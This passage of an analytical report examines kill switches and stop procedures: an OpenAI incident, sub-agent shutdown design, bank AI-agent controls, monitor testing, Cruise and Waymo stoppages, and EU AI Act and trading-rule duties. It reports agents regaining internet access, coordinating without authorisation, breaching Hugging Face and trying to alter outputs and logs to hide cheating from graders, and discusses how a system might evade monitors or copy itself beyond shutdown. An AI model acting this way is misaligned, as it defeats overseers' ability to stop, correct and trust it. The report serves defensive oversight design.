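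Before the incident, examiners from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency were asking banks whether they had kill switches and who could intervene, according to the Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters story from June. The examiners were gathering information and had not set specific requirements.

### Whether the new monitoring would have been in time

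OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors were not running on these tests in July, and OpenAI made the estimate after learning what the agents had done. During its investigation, it also improved how well its monitors recognise the kinds of behaviour involved. A different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to detect.

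The estimate is plausible. Agents regained internet access just after midnight on 8 July, and the first data leaked from Hugging Face early on 11 July, so a monitor had about three days to find something. But a page alerts staff and does not itself stop the agents. If OpenAI claimed that the page would have prevented the breach, it would also have to assume that staff understood the alert and paused the right runs.

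### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

An agent can divide a large job by starting other agents, called sub-agents. OpenAI trains its most advanced models to do this when they have a tool for it. A sub-agent often runs as a separate program with its own session and credentials, so it may keep working after its parent stops.

The number of agents can grow quickly. Suppose a bank's agent starts five sub-agents to review loan files. Each of those starts five more, and each of the new ones does the same. The bank now has 155 sub-agents (5 + 25 + 125), and a command that stops only the original agent leaves them all running. Three remedies address this.

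**Passing the shutdown down the chain.** The system records which agent started each sub-agent, and a command to stop the parent also stops every agent below it. A separate program should pass on the command, because a crashed or malfunctioning parent may not do it. The program should block new launches first, or a sub-agent could start replacements during the shutdown. OpenAI staff began stopping runs on the afternoon of 19 July but did not fully block new launches until the next day. The framework tests showed that even a complete shutdown may not stop tool calls already in progress.

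**Fixed lifespans.** Each sub-agent's credentials expire after, say, 15 minutes unless a program outside the agent renews them. This works even if the stop command never arrives or the record of sub-agents is incomplete. If each of the 155 sub-agents takes two actions a minute, together they can take at most 4,650 actions once renewals stop. A five-minute lifespan would reduce this to 1,550 but require more renewals, and a brief fault in the renewal program could interrupt legitimate work.

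Each agent was limited to five sub-agents, but the total still reached 155 across three levels, and a fourth level would raise it to 780. The bank needs to cap the total number of sub-agents. If that cap were 20 and each sub-agent had a lifespan of five minutes, together they could take at most 200 actions after losing their parent agent.

In the exposure formula, the cap limits the rate of damage, while the shutdown and the lifespan limit how long it lasts. A working shutdown is the fastest of the three, but if it fails, the cap and the lifespan still protect the bank.

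None of this would have been enough at OpenAI, because many of the July agents came from separate runs with no common parent and found each other through a shared service. Stopping them required a command that selected agents by type, or one that cut off the service.

Responsibility can also end partway down the chain. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems where one organisation governs every agent from those that several organisations share. In a shared system, no single organisation can control all the agents. If a bank's agent hands a valuation to a surveyor's agent, the bank can cut off the surveyor's agent from the bank's systems, but it can only ask the surveyor to shut the agent down.

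### What US banks changed

Banks responded to the incident by restricting their own agents. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) describes measures at several large and mid-sized US banks, which it does not name:

| Measure | Number of sources |
|---|---|
| Separating agents from critical systems and getting better at detecting harmful activity | Four |
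| Restricting agents' credentials, and keeping test environments apart from daily operations | Two |
| Limiting how long agents can keep working | One |
| Keeping passwords and records out of agents' reach | One |
| Planning how to keep operating if an agent has to shut down | One |

The story cites anonymous sources and doesn't report how many banks have adopted each measure or whether any has worked in an emergency. The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), which retells the Reuters story, adds that no bank had suffered an incident like OpenAI's. It reports that banks were also reviewing kill switches that disconnect an agent and identify any processes it has created, which a bank must do to find sub-agents.

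OpenAI's findings partly support limits on running time. The more reasoning its agents did on a task, the more likely they were to join the unauthorised communication. Most were stuck, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. A time limit would have ended many of these attempts, and little would have been lost. It might be less useful at a bank, where a long-running agent may just have many files to process.

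Keeping records where an agent cannot alter them protects the evidence staff need to decide whether to stop it. The models in the July incident sometimes tried to alter their own outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed to falsify tool-use records changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on.

Banks are also starting to treat agents more like employees, with defined credentials and permissions. JPMorgan Chase objects to the phrase "synthetic employees" in a statement published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body. It would rather firms focused on tracing which person, program or other agent started or approved an agent. The same information must pass from parent to sub-agent for a shutdown to work.

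These measures are separate from banks' restrictions on outside agents that log in to customers' accounts. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) lists JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley among the banks that have limited or blocked such agents. Blocking an outside agent may annoy customers, but it doesn't interrupt the bank's own work.

### Running a bank without its agents

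When a bank stops one of its own agents, a person or another system has to take over the work. One of Reuters' sources said banks were testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. A loan application can usually wait until the next day, but a payment needs a fraud check within seconds. If the fraud agent is off and the bank has no substitute, it must either let payments through unchecked (fail open) or hold them (fail closed).

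Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US deposit insurer, told American Banker that cutting off an AI system in the middle of payments or fraud screening without a fallback would itself be an incident. Meghji recommends slowing the system down first, then restricting it, then requiring human approval, and stopping it completely only as a last resort. These steps suit a fault that develops gradually, but working through them would waste time if the fault spread quickly, so the bank should also be able to stop the system immediately.

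Many banks appear unready. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* covers a survey of 230 US banking professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer in the first half of 2026. Asked where their bank was least prepared for AI risk, 34 percent chose kill-switch procedures and 38 percent chose reporting AI failures to regulators. The headline's 72 percent is the sum of these two figures. Neither figure shows how many banks lack a kill switch, because a respondent's bank may have a weak one, or have none but be even less prepared in another area.

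### Four sizes of stop

Companies can also buy a kill switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, which belongs to the software company Salesforce. It offers four scopes, illustrated here with a bank's loan service:

| Scope | What would stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| Request | One credit check | Other work on the same application |
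| Session | All the agent's work on one application | The agent's other applications |
| Agent | The loan agent, for every applicant | The bank's other agents |
| Account | Every agent in the bank's account | Work that does not depend on those agents |

A narrow stop disrupts less, but staff have to know where the fault is. If they don't, it is safer to start with a wide stop and reconnect the healthy parts afterwards. On 19 July OpenAI's staff would have had no basis for choosing a single session to stop.

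According to MuleSoft, the product blocks the credentials an agent needs, and the order to stop "holds, even if the agent tries to evade it". Axios cites no independent test of this claim. A useful test would be to instruct a capable agent to keep working after the order and measure the time between the order and the agent's last action.

### Whether a capable system could avoid the switch

Sceptics argue that nobody has shown that a switch works against a capable system that tries to avoid it. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop such a system, and points out that a powerful AI runs on many computers, so unplugging one would not stop it. According to OpenAI, the agents in the July incident were trying to solve their test tasks, so shutting them down did not test whether a switch works against a system that aims to stay on.

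The usual reply is that a good kill switch doesn't need the agent's cooperation, because it cuts off the credentials and computing power the agent needs to act. This is a strong argument against relying on requests to stop, but it holds only if the operator controls everything the agent uses.

Revoking credentials is the weaker half of the response. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on 5 July, but agents were back on the internet three days later. The agents also obtained credentials issued by other organisations, which OpenAI could not cancel. OpenAI had to contact Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials.

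Cutting off computing power is more reliable, because an agent needs its model to choose each step. If the model runs only on the operator's servers, ending the run stops the agent from making new decisions, although programs it has already started elsewhere may continue. This no longer holds if the agent has copied its model to computers the operator doesn't control. Isolation and security measures have to prevent that copying before the operator tries to shut the agent down.

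In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed building the control into AI chips, which would run only with a valid licence. A copied model would need licensed chips wherever it ran. Axios notes that existing versions of this technology would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to get around it, and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips included it.

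Even a kill switch that an AI system can't resist is useless if nobody knows when to use it. Axios reports that Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Anthropic ran the monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 every time, 12 only sometimes and 20 never. Repeating the check would help with the 12 but not with the 20. A system trying to avoid being stopped would do best to behave as in those 20 attacks, because it would then not need to defeat the switch.

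## When stopping is itself the hazard: driverless cars in San Francisco

Switching off a refund agent prevents it from paying anyone, but a driverless car that stops still takes up part of the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then moved again and dragged her along the street. In December 2025, a power cut in the city left cars run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, standing at dark traffic signals while they waited for a person to confirm that they could cross.

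### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car cannot finish its trip, for example because a sensor has failed, its software should bring it to a minimal risk condition. The California Department of Motor Vehicles regulation *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash.

Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" need not carry the lowest possible risk, despite its name. The definition also covers only crash risk, so a stopped car can meet it while blocking a fire engine.

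For commercial service, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* goes somewhat further. It requires a company to describe how its cars will stop safely after a failure, which includes moving clear of active lanes "to the extent practicable". Clearing the lane is usually better for traffic, but it is safe only if the software correctly detects what is around and underneath the car.

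### The Cruise car that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Koopman reconstructed the next nine seconds from two reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Cruise car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
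| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car |
| 5.8 | The software detects a slipping wheel and starts to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after a side impact. The car's body partly hid the pedestrian from its laser sensors. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not identify them. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and might have gone as far as 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel slip.

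Cruise's consultants identified no hardware or software failure, so a monitor that checked only for broken parts would not have prevented the manoeuvre. A short wait probably would have. The remote staff saw and heard on a slightly delayed feed that the car had hit someone, but by then it was already moving. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if this blocks traffic. He suggests that public criticism of earlier incidents in which cars were stranded in traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the lane so quickly.

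Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars that November. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a summary by the US road safety regulator, quotes Cruise as saying that an updated car "would have remained stationary" in the October crash.

Cruise kept its fleet on the road after the collision. California suspended the company's driverless permits 22 days later, on 24 October. According to Cruise, one of the state's reasons was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. Cruise had stopped operating by the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025.

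### Waymo's cars at dark traffic signals

Waiting for a person would have helped the pedestrian in 2023, but it caused much of Waymo's trouble during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city. Fortune (2025) reported that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed Waymo cars stopped mid-street with their hazard lights flashing.

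Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it can cross. The car fails closed, meaning that it stays where it is until it gets an answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. In over 96 percent of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars.

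The city's account is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together, the two filings give this sequence:

| Time on 20 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
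| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car blocking a fire crew |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports of stuck cars |

Waymo told the regulator that its cars had no notable problems at traffic lights that had lost power in the first few hours of the power cut. That may be true of the fleet as a whole, but one car held up the crew at the fire that had caused the power cut.

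### Why the delay kept growing

Remote confirmation works well when cars need it at different times. In a power cut, many cars reach dark signals at once. Suppose a team can answer 40 requests a minute, and a fleet of 800 cars normally sends 30. The team keeps up easily. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 every minute:

| Minutes since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
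|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 600 | 15 minutes |

These figures assume that requests keep arriving at the same rate. In practice the backlog's growth would slow, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. With 800 cars, the backlog would level off at about 270, and each request would take nearly seven minutes. The team would then keep up with new requests, but only because a third of the fleet would be stopped.

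A small trial would not reveal this problem. If ten cars requested help at the same rate as those in the example, the team would receive fewer than one request a minute and would answer almost immediately. Waymo introduced its confirmation checks during its early deployment and says it is now adapting them to its current scale.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars. If one in ten of the 829 cars in the blackout area had requested help at once, they would have needed 83 assistants.

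Koopman told Fortune that the problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. More staff would have helped, and Waymo says it has improved its staffing for major incidents, although it gave the city no numbers. But a larger emergency could overwhelm a larger team too, so reducing the number of requests is also important.

Waymo has made two changes that should do this. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and lets them cross dark signals with fewer confirmations. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can act sooner.

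Fewer confirmations also mean fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake. Waymo does not say in either account how many of the 7,000 crossings followed a confirmation, so that figure is weak evidence of how safely the cars cross without one. A time limit might be a reasonable compromise. If the car got no answer within a minute, it would look for a place to park away from the junction.

### Stopping the service without clearing the streets

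When Waymo suspended service, it told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. This was sensible, but it took time, and a command that ends new trips does not remove the cars already on the road. The city received most of its reports after the suspension.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because staff were busy with the emergency and did not record everything. The city also acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

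Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline, the city's fallback when a car got stuck, 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo blamed the slow answers on the surge in remote requests, which was also why the cars had failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the blackout knocked out mobile networks, which could cut cars off from remote help even if enough staff were available.

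Waymo had received a warning six months earlier. On 8 June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Orders to leave an area

California's emergency officials can order driverless cars to leave or avoid an area by sending the company an emergency geofencing message. *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). Companies must also respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations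 Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

The two-minute limit covers how quickly a company must instruct its cars, not how quickly the cars must leave. During the blackout, the city told companies at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. to avoid the area of a fire, but at 5:43 a Waymo car was still blocking a nearby street. Under the new rule, Waymo would have had to instruct its cars by 5:34. The instruction could have kept other cars away, but it would not have moved one that was already stuck.

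A quick answer on the hotline is similarly limited, because it doesn't always get the car moved quickly. Staff first asked Waymo to move the car blocking the ambulance at 5:28 p.m., and at 5:55 they were still asking when a field team would arrive. San Francisco's fire department says that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car, so firefighters have to do it themselves. With a faster answer, firefighters would at least learn sooner that they need to move the car.

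At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" notices directly to its software. A direct connection would save time when staff are overloaded, but it would need protection against false messages, since anyone who could send one might divert a whole fleet.

### Other stoppages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), an article on the website Oddity Central, cites the city's traffic police, who began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. Some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside. Some could not open the doors, while others were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. The article gives no established cause, so it is unclear whether a remote service, a software update or something else stopped the cars.

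In another Waymo incident in San Francisco, some cars ran out of charge in gridlock over the Fourth of July holiday and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). A car with a flat battery cannot pull over or respond to an order to leave, so a company needs to call cars back while they still have enough charge to get out of a jam.

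In November, Waymo paused service in the city during a storm. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Stopping before deep water is right for a single car, but several cars that stop on the same street can block it.

### Which state is safe, and who has tested it

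The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "safe state" for the result of stopping a system, but no single state is safe for a car in every situation:

| Situation | Risk of staying | Risk of moving |
|---|---|---|
| The car has hit a person | It blocks the lane | It drags someone trapped underneath |
| A traffic signal is dark | It blocks the junction | It crosses when it should have waited |
| The street is flooded | It causes a traffic jam | It drives into deep water |
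| A fire crew needs the street | It delays the crew | It gets in the way somewhere else |

The software therefore has to recognise the situation before it can choose a safe response. When it is unsure, a person can help, but only if one is available. A company has to test both the software's recognition and the availability of human help, and the second test needs many cars.

Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules, because its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals and it had already identified improvements. It also says its cars have 88 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. If so, that is a strong reason to keep the cars on the road. But a crash rate does not include harm to a patient whose ambulance arrives 40 minutes late, and thousands of successful crossings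 do not show whether staff can cope when hundreds of cars need help.

San Francisco wants the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. It also wants companies to test those plans with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road. Koopman, quoted in a Reuters analysis republished by LexisNexis, argues that after the blackout regulators should demand proof that a company could handle an earthquake. California's new rules require companies to explain how they test their incident response plans, for example through simulations, dry runs or tabletop exercises. That requirement does not specify how many cars a test must cover.

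A company could run much of such a test without blocking any streets. It could replay the 20 December requests to its remote staff, then double the number of cars, cut some of their connections and have dispatchers call the hotline at the same time. The test should measure how long each simulated car blocks the road as well as how many cross safely. Waymo's published accounts of its changes since the blackout don't report results from such a test.

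## What EU law requires: the AI Act's stop procedure and the trading rules' kill function

EU law requires some automated systems to have a control that stops them. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, does so in one broad sentence about coming to a halt in a "safe state". Delegated Regulation 2017/589, the EU's nearest equivalent to the US Market Access Rule, sets out in detail what firms that trade by algorithm must be able to stop. This section's example is an invented bank that uses AI to decide on personal loans and to trade shares.

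### Which AI systems are high-risk

The AI Act's stop duty applies only to high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. Or it can have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment and essential services.

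The bank's lending system qualifies under Annex III, which McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* says covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness, unless it is used to detect fraud. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines count mortgages and bank accounts as essential services, but not stock trading or premium credit cards. The bank's trading system doesn't evaluate anyone's creditworthiness, and nothing else in Annex III covers it.

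Some systems with an Annex III use are exempt because they pose no significant risk, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task. A program that only sorts payslips into folders would probably qualify. But a system that profiles people is always high-risk. The lending system does this when it uses personal data to judge applicants, so it can't use the exemption.

Because of the exception for fraud detection, Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't cover the bank's fraud checks, though general EU rules on banks' computer systems still do. The bank needs a stop plan for these checks more than it does for loans, because payments can't wait while the checks are off. Refund agents and coding agents like Replit's would usually fall outside Article 14 too. The article also doesn't apply directly to cars or, since July 2026, to machinery. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU)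 2026/1744* (2026) requires the Commission to add matching requirements for AI to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The stop button in Article 14

*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to let its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, decide not to use it, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

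The provider, which develops the system, can build these measures into it or specify measures for the deployer, which uses the system, to take. A bank that develops its own lending system is both provider and deployer.

Article 14 doesn't define a safe state or set a time limit for reaching it. Suppose bank staff stop a credit-scoring system while 300 loan applications are waiting for a score. If other software treats a missing score as zero, the bank will send out 300 rejections. Cloudflare's older proxy had a similar fault when it gave every visitor a bot score of zero. A safer halt would mark the applications as undecided and pass them to staff.

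The wording is also unclear about how quickly the system must stop. The bank might argue that finishing the current batch of applications first is proportionate, because stopping loan decisions is less urgent than stopping a moving machine. That would be reasonable for a batch of ten, but not for an overnight run of 2,000.

### Backup plans, corrections and suspension

Staff need a way to handle loans after the stop, but the Act does not clearly require one. *Article 15* (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. It says robustness "may" come from redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". A bank without a backup plan could therefore comply if its other measures were good enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings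 in the article's provisions on both.

Article 20 of the AI Act requires a provider with reason to think that its system breaches the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Withdrawing a system keeps it from reaching new users, and recalling it can mean switching it off for existing ones. If the system also presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

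Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer that has reason to think a system may present a risk even when used as instructed must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Authority matters for the stop button because an employee who needs a committee's permission to press it can't stop the system promptly.

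Article 26 treats a bank as having met its duty to monitor the system if it follows the governance rules in financial services law. The exemption mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend use still appears to apply.

### Later dates and missing standards

None of these duties applied to the lending system in December 2026. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as their start date, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

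One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a standard on quality management in October 2026, but the rest were still in development. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guideline on human oversight and another on robustness, which has a section on redundancy and backup plans.

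Older systems can also avoid the duties under the new dates. Article 14 will apply to a lending system the bank starts using in November 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. Lenders retrain their models as the economy changes, so whether Article 14 applies could depend on whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

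### The kill function and order limits

The trading rules cover algorithms whether or not they use AI. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client was responsible for each order, which lets it cancel one algorithm's orders without disturbing the rest. Better Regulation's legal database entry, *Article 12 Kill functionality*, lists no known changes to the article since it began to apply on 3 January 2018.

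The kill function cancels orders but doesn't reverse trades. Suppose the bank's algorithm has bought €18 million of shares by mistake and has another 1,200 orders open. The kill function removes the 1,200 orders, but the bank still owns the shares. If the algorithm keeps running and sends 50 orders a second, it will replace them all in 24 seconds. A firm therefore also has to be able to shut down its algorithm. Article 14 of the regulation requires it to do so without creating disorderly trading, which is the trading rules' counterpart to a safe state.

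Article 15 of the regulation is the legal basis for the order limits that ESMA expects of firms. It covers an order's price, value and volume, the number of messages an algorithm sends, and how often the algorithm can repeat a strategy before a person re-enables it. The firm must count each order towards these limits as soon as it sends the order. The refund shop needed to do the same for its daily cap.

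A firm can submit an order that a limit has blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the exception and a designated person has to authorise it, so a trader cannot override the block alone.

Article 16 requires the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function to monitor it in real time. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event, and the regulation also requires a process for responding to them. Prompt alerts did not help Citigroup, because the desk receiving them did not escalate them.

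Under Article 9, the firm assesses its own systems and controls every year. Risk managers write a report, internal auditors check it, senior managers approve it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. As part of the assessment, the firm tests whether its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months.

Trading venues must also have their own kill function. The FCA's copy of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's orders on request if the member can't delete them itself. This gives the bank a second way to stop its orders, without relying on its own computers. The AI Act has no equivalent for the lending system.

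### What an inspector could test at the bank

An inspector could test both systems with artificial loan applications and orders, without touching real customers or markets:

| What to check | Lending system | Trading system |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Start 60 applications, press stop, and count the decisions that still go out | Place 500 orders at three venues, use the kill function, and count the orders still open |
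| State after the stop | Check whether unfinished applications are undecided or rejected | Check whether the algorithm sends new orders |
| Authority | Ask the person on duty to stop the system without calling a manager | Ask a trader to release a blocked order alone, which should fail |
| Limits | No numerical limits to test | Submit orders that break each limit |
| Detection | Insert wrong decisions and see whether staff notice | Trigger an alert and time it |
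| Records | Look for at least six months of logs | Choose ten orders and ask which algorithm and trader sent them |

The trading tests mostly have clear results. If an alert takes nine seconds, the bank has broken the rule. But the rules don't say how many seconds "immediately" allows for cancelling orders, and they let the bank choose the size of its limits. Citigroup's limit on single orders was too high to stop most of the erroneous ones, so an inspector should also compare the limits with the bank's ordinary trades.

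If five of the 60 loan applications receive a decision after someone presses stop, the inspector has to judge whether that is proportionate. It might be acceptable if the bank has only sent letters that it can correct the next day, but it would be harder to defend if the bank has already paid out the loans.

### Which duties software can enforce

Some of these duties can become hard limits and others can't. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a way to tell them apart. A rule is a strong candidate for automatic enforcement only if it meets four conditions:

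1. The system can see the event before it happens.
2. The rule is definite enough for a program to apply.
3. The organisation can tolerate the interruption.
4. Reviewing the action afterwards would be too late.

Koch's example is an agent that buys supplies for a company. A program can easily enforce a rule that purchases above €5,000 need a person's approval, because it can check the price before it places the order. It can't enforce a rule that the ranking of suppliers must be "fair, explainable, and contestable", because each of those words needs interpretation. Koch would leave that to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review.

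Koch developed the method for international standards, not EU law, and hasn't tested it in a working system. But the conditions also suit the bank's duties:

| Duty | Visible beforehand | Definite rule | Tolerable interruption | Later review too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block orders above the maximum value | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Get approval before releasing a blocked order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
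| Send no loan decisions after a stop | Yes | Yes | Yes, if staff can take over | Yes, if the bank pays out at once |
| Suspend the lending system if it may present a risk | Rarely | No | Only with a backup | Often |
| Respect applicants' rights | Not from one decision | No | Depends on the case | Sometimes |

Software is better at enforcing a stop than at deciding when one is needed. Once a person suspends the lending system, an enforcement point can reject every further decision, including any from a process that staff forgot to turn off. But the reason for suspending it might be a pattern across 5,000 applications, which someone has to notice and interpret.

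The bank could automate part of that judgement with, for example, a circuit breaker that pauses the system if women's approval rate falls more than five percentage points below men's over a week. That would be a useful warning, but the breaker might trip because that week's applicants had different incomes, and it could miss unfair treatment that left the two rates equal. A bank that treated it as proof of fair lending would be making the mistake Koch warns against, narrowing a broad requirement into "a misleading heuristic".

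### Detailed rules or general duties

The case for detailed rules is that engineers know what to build and inspectors know what to test. The trading rules have been in force for almost nine years, while the AI Act's stop duty does not yet apply, partly because the standards that explain it are not ready. Vague duties can also favour a company that writes good documents over one that builds good controls. Koch points out that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent lacks meaningful controls as it runs.

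The Commission adopted the trading regulation in July 2016, long before banks had today's AI models, but its detailed rules have held up fairly well because they limit what an algorithm does, regardless of how it works. A maximum order value, for example, works just as well on an order from a neural network. A rule that prescribed a particular kind of algorithm would probably have needed replacing by now.

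Common rules are possible for trading because every order has a price and a volume. The AI Act, however, covers systems as different as exam graders, credit models and medical devices, which have no comparable unit. Requiring every system to halt within one second could cause harm, for example by cutting off a patient's treatment. The Act's general wording lets the designer choose a halt that is safe for the particular system.

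Detailed rules can also encourage firms to do only what the rules list. Citigroup had many controls, but they didn't prevent the incident for which it was fined more than £61 million. A general duty to keep the whole system under control lets a regulator act when a firm has every required control but the controls don't work in combination. The EU trading rules include such duties alongside their specific limits.

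Standards could make the AI Act's stop duty easier to test without setting the same limit for every system. Article 15 already requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Standards could likewise ask them to declare how quickly the system stops, what happens to unfinished work, and who can restart it. The bank might declare that no loan decision will go out more than ten seconds after someone presses stop, and an inspector could time this.
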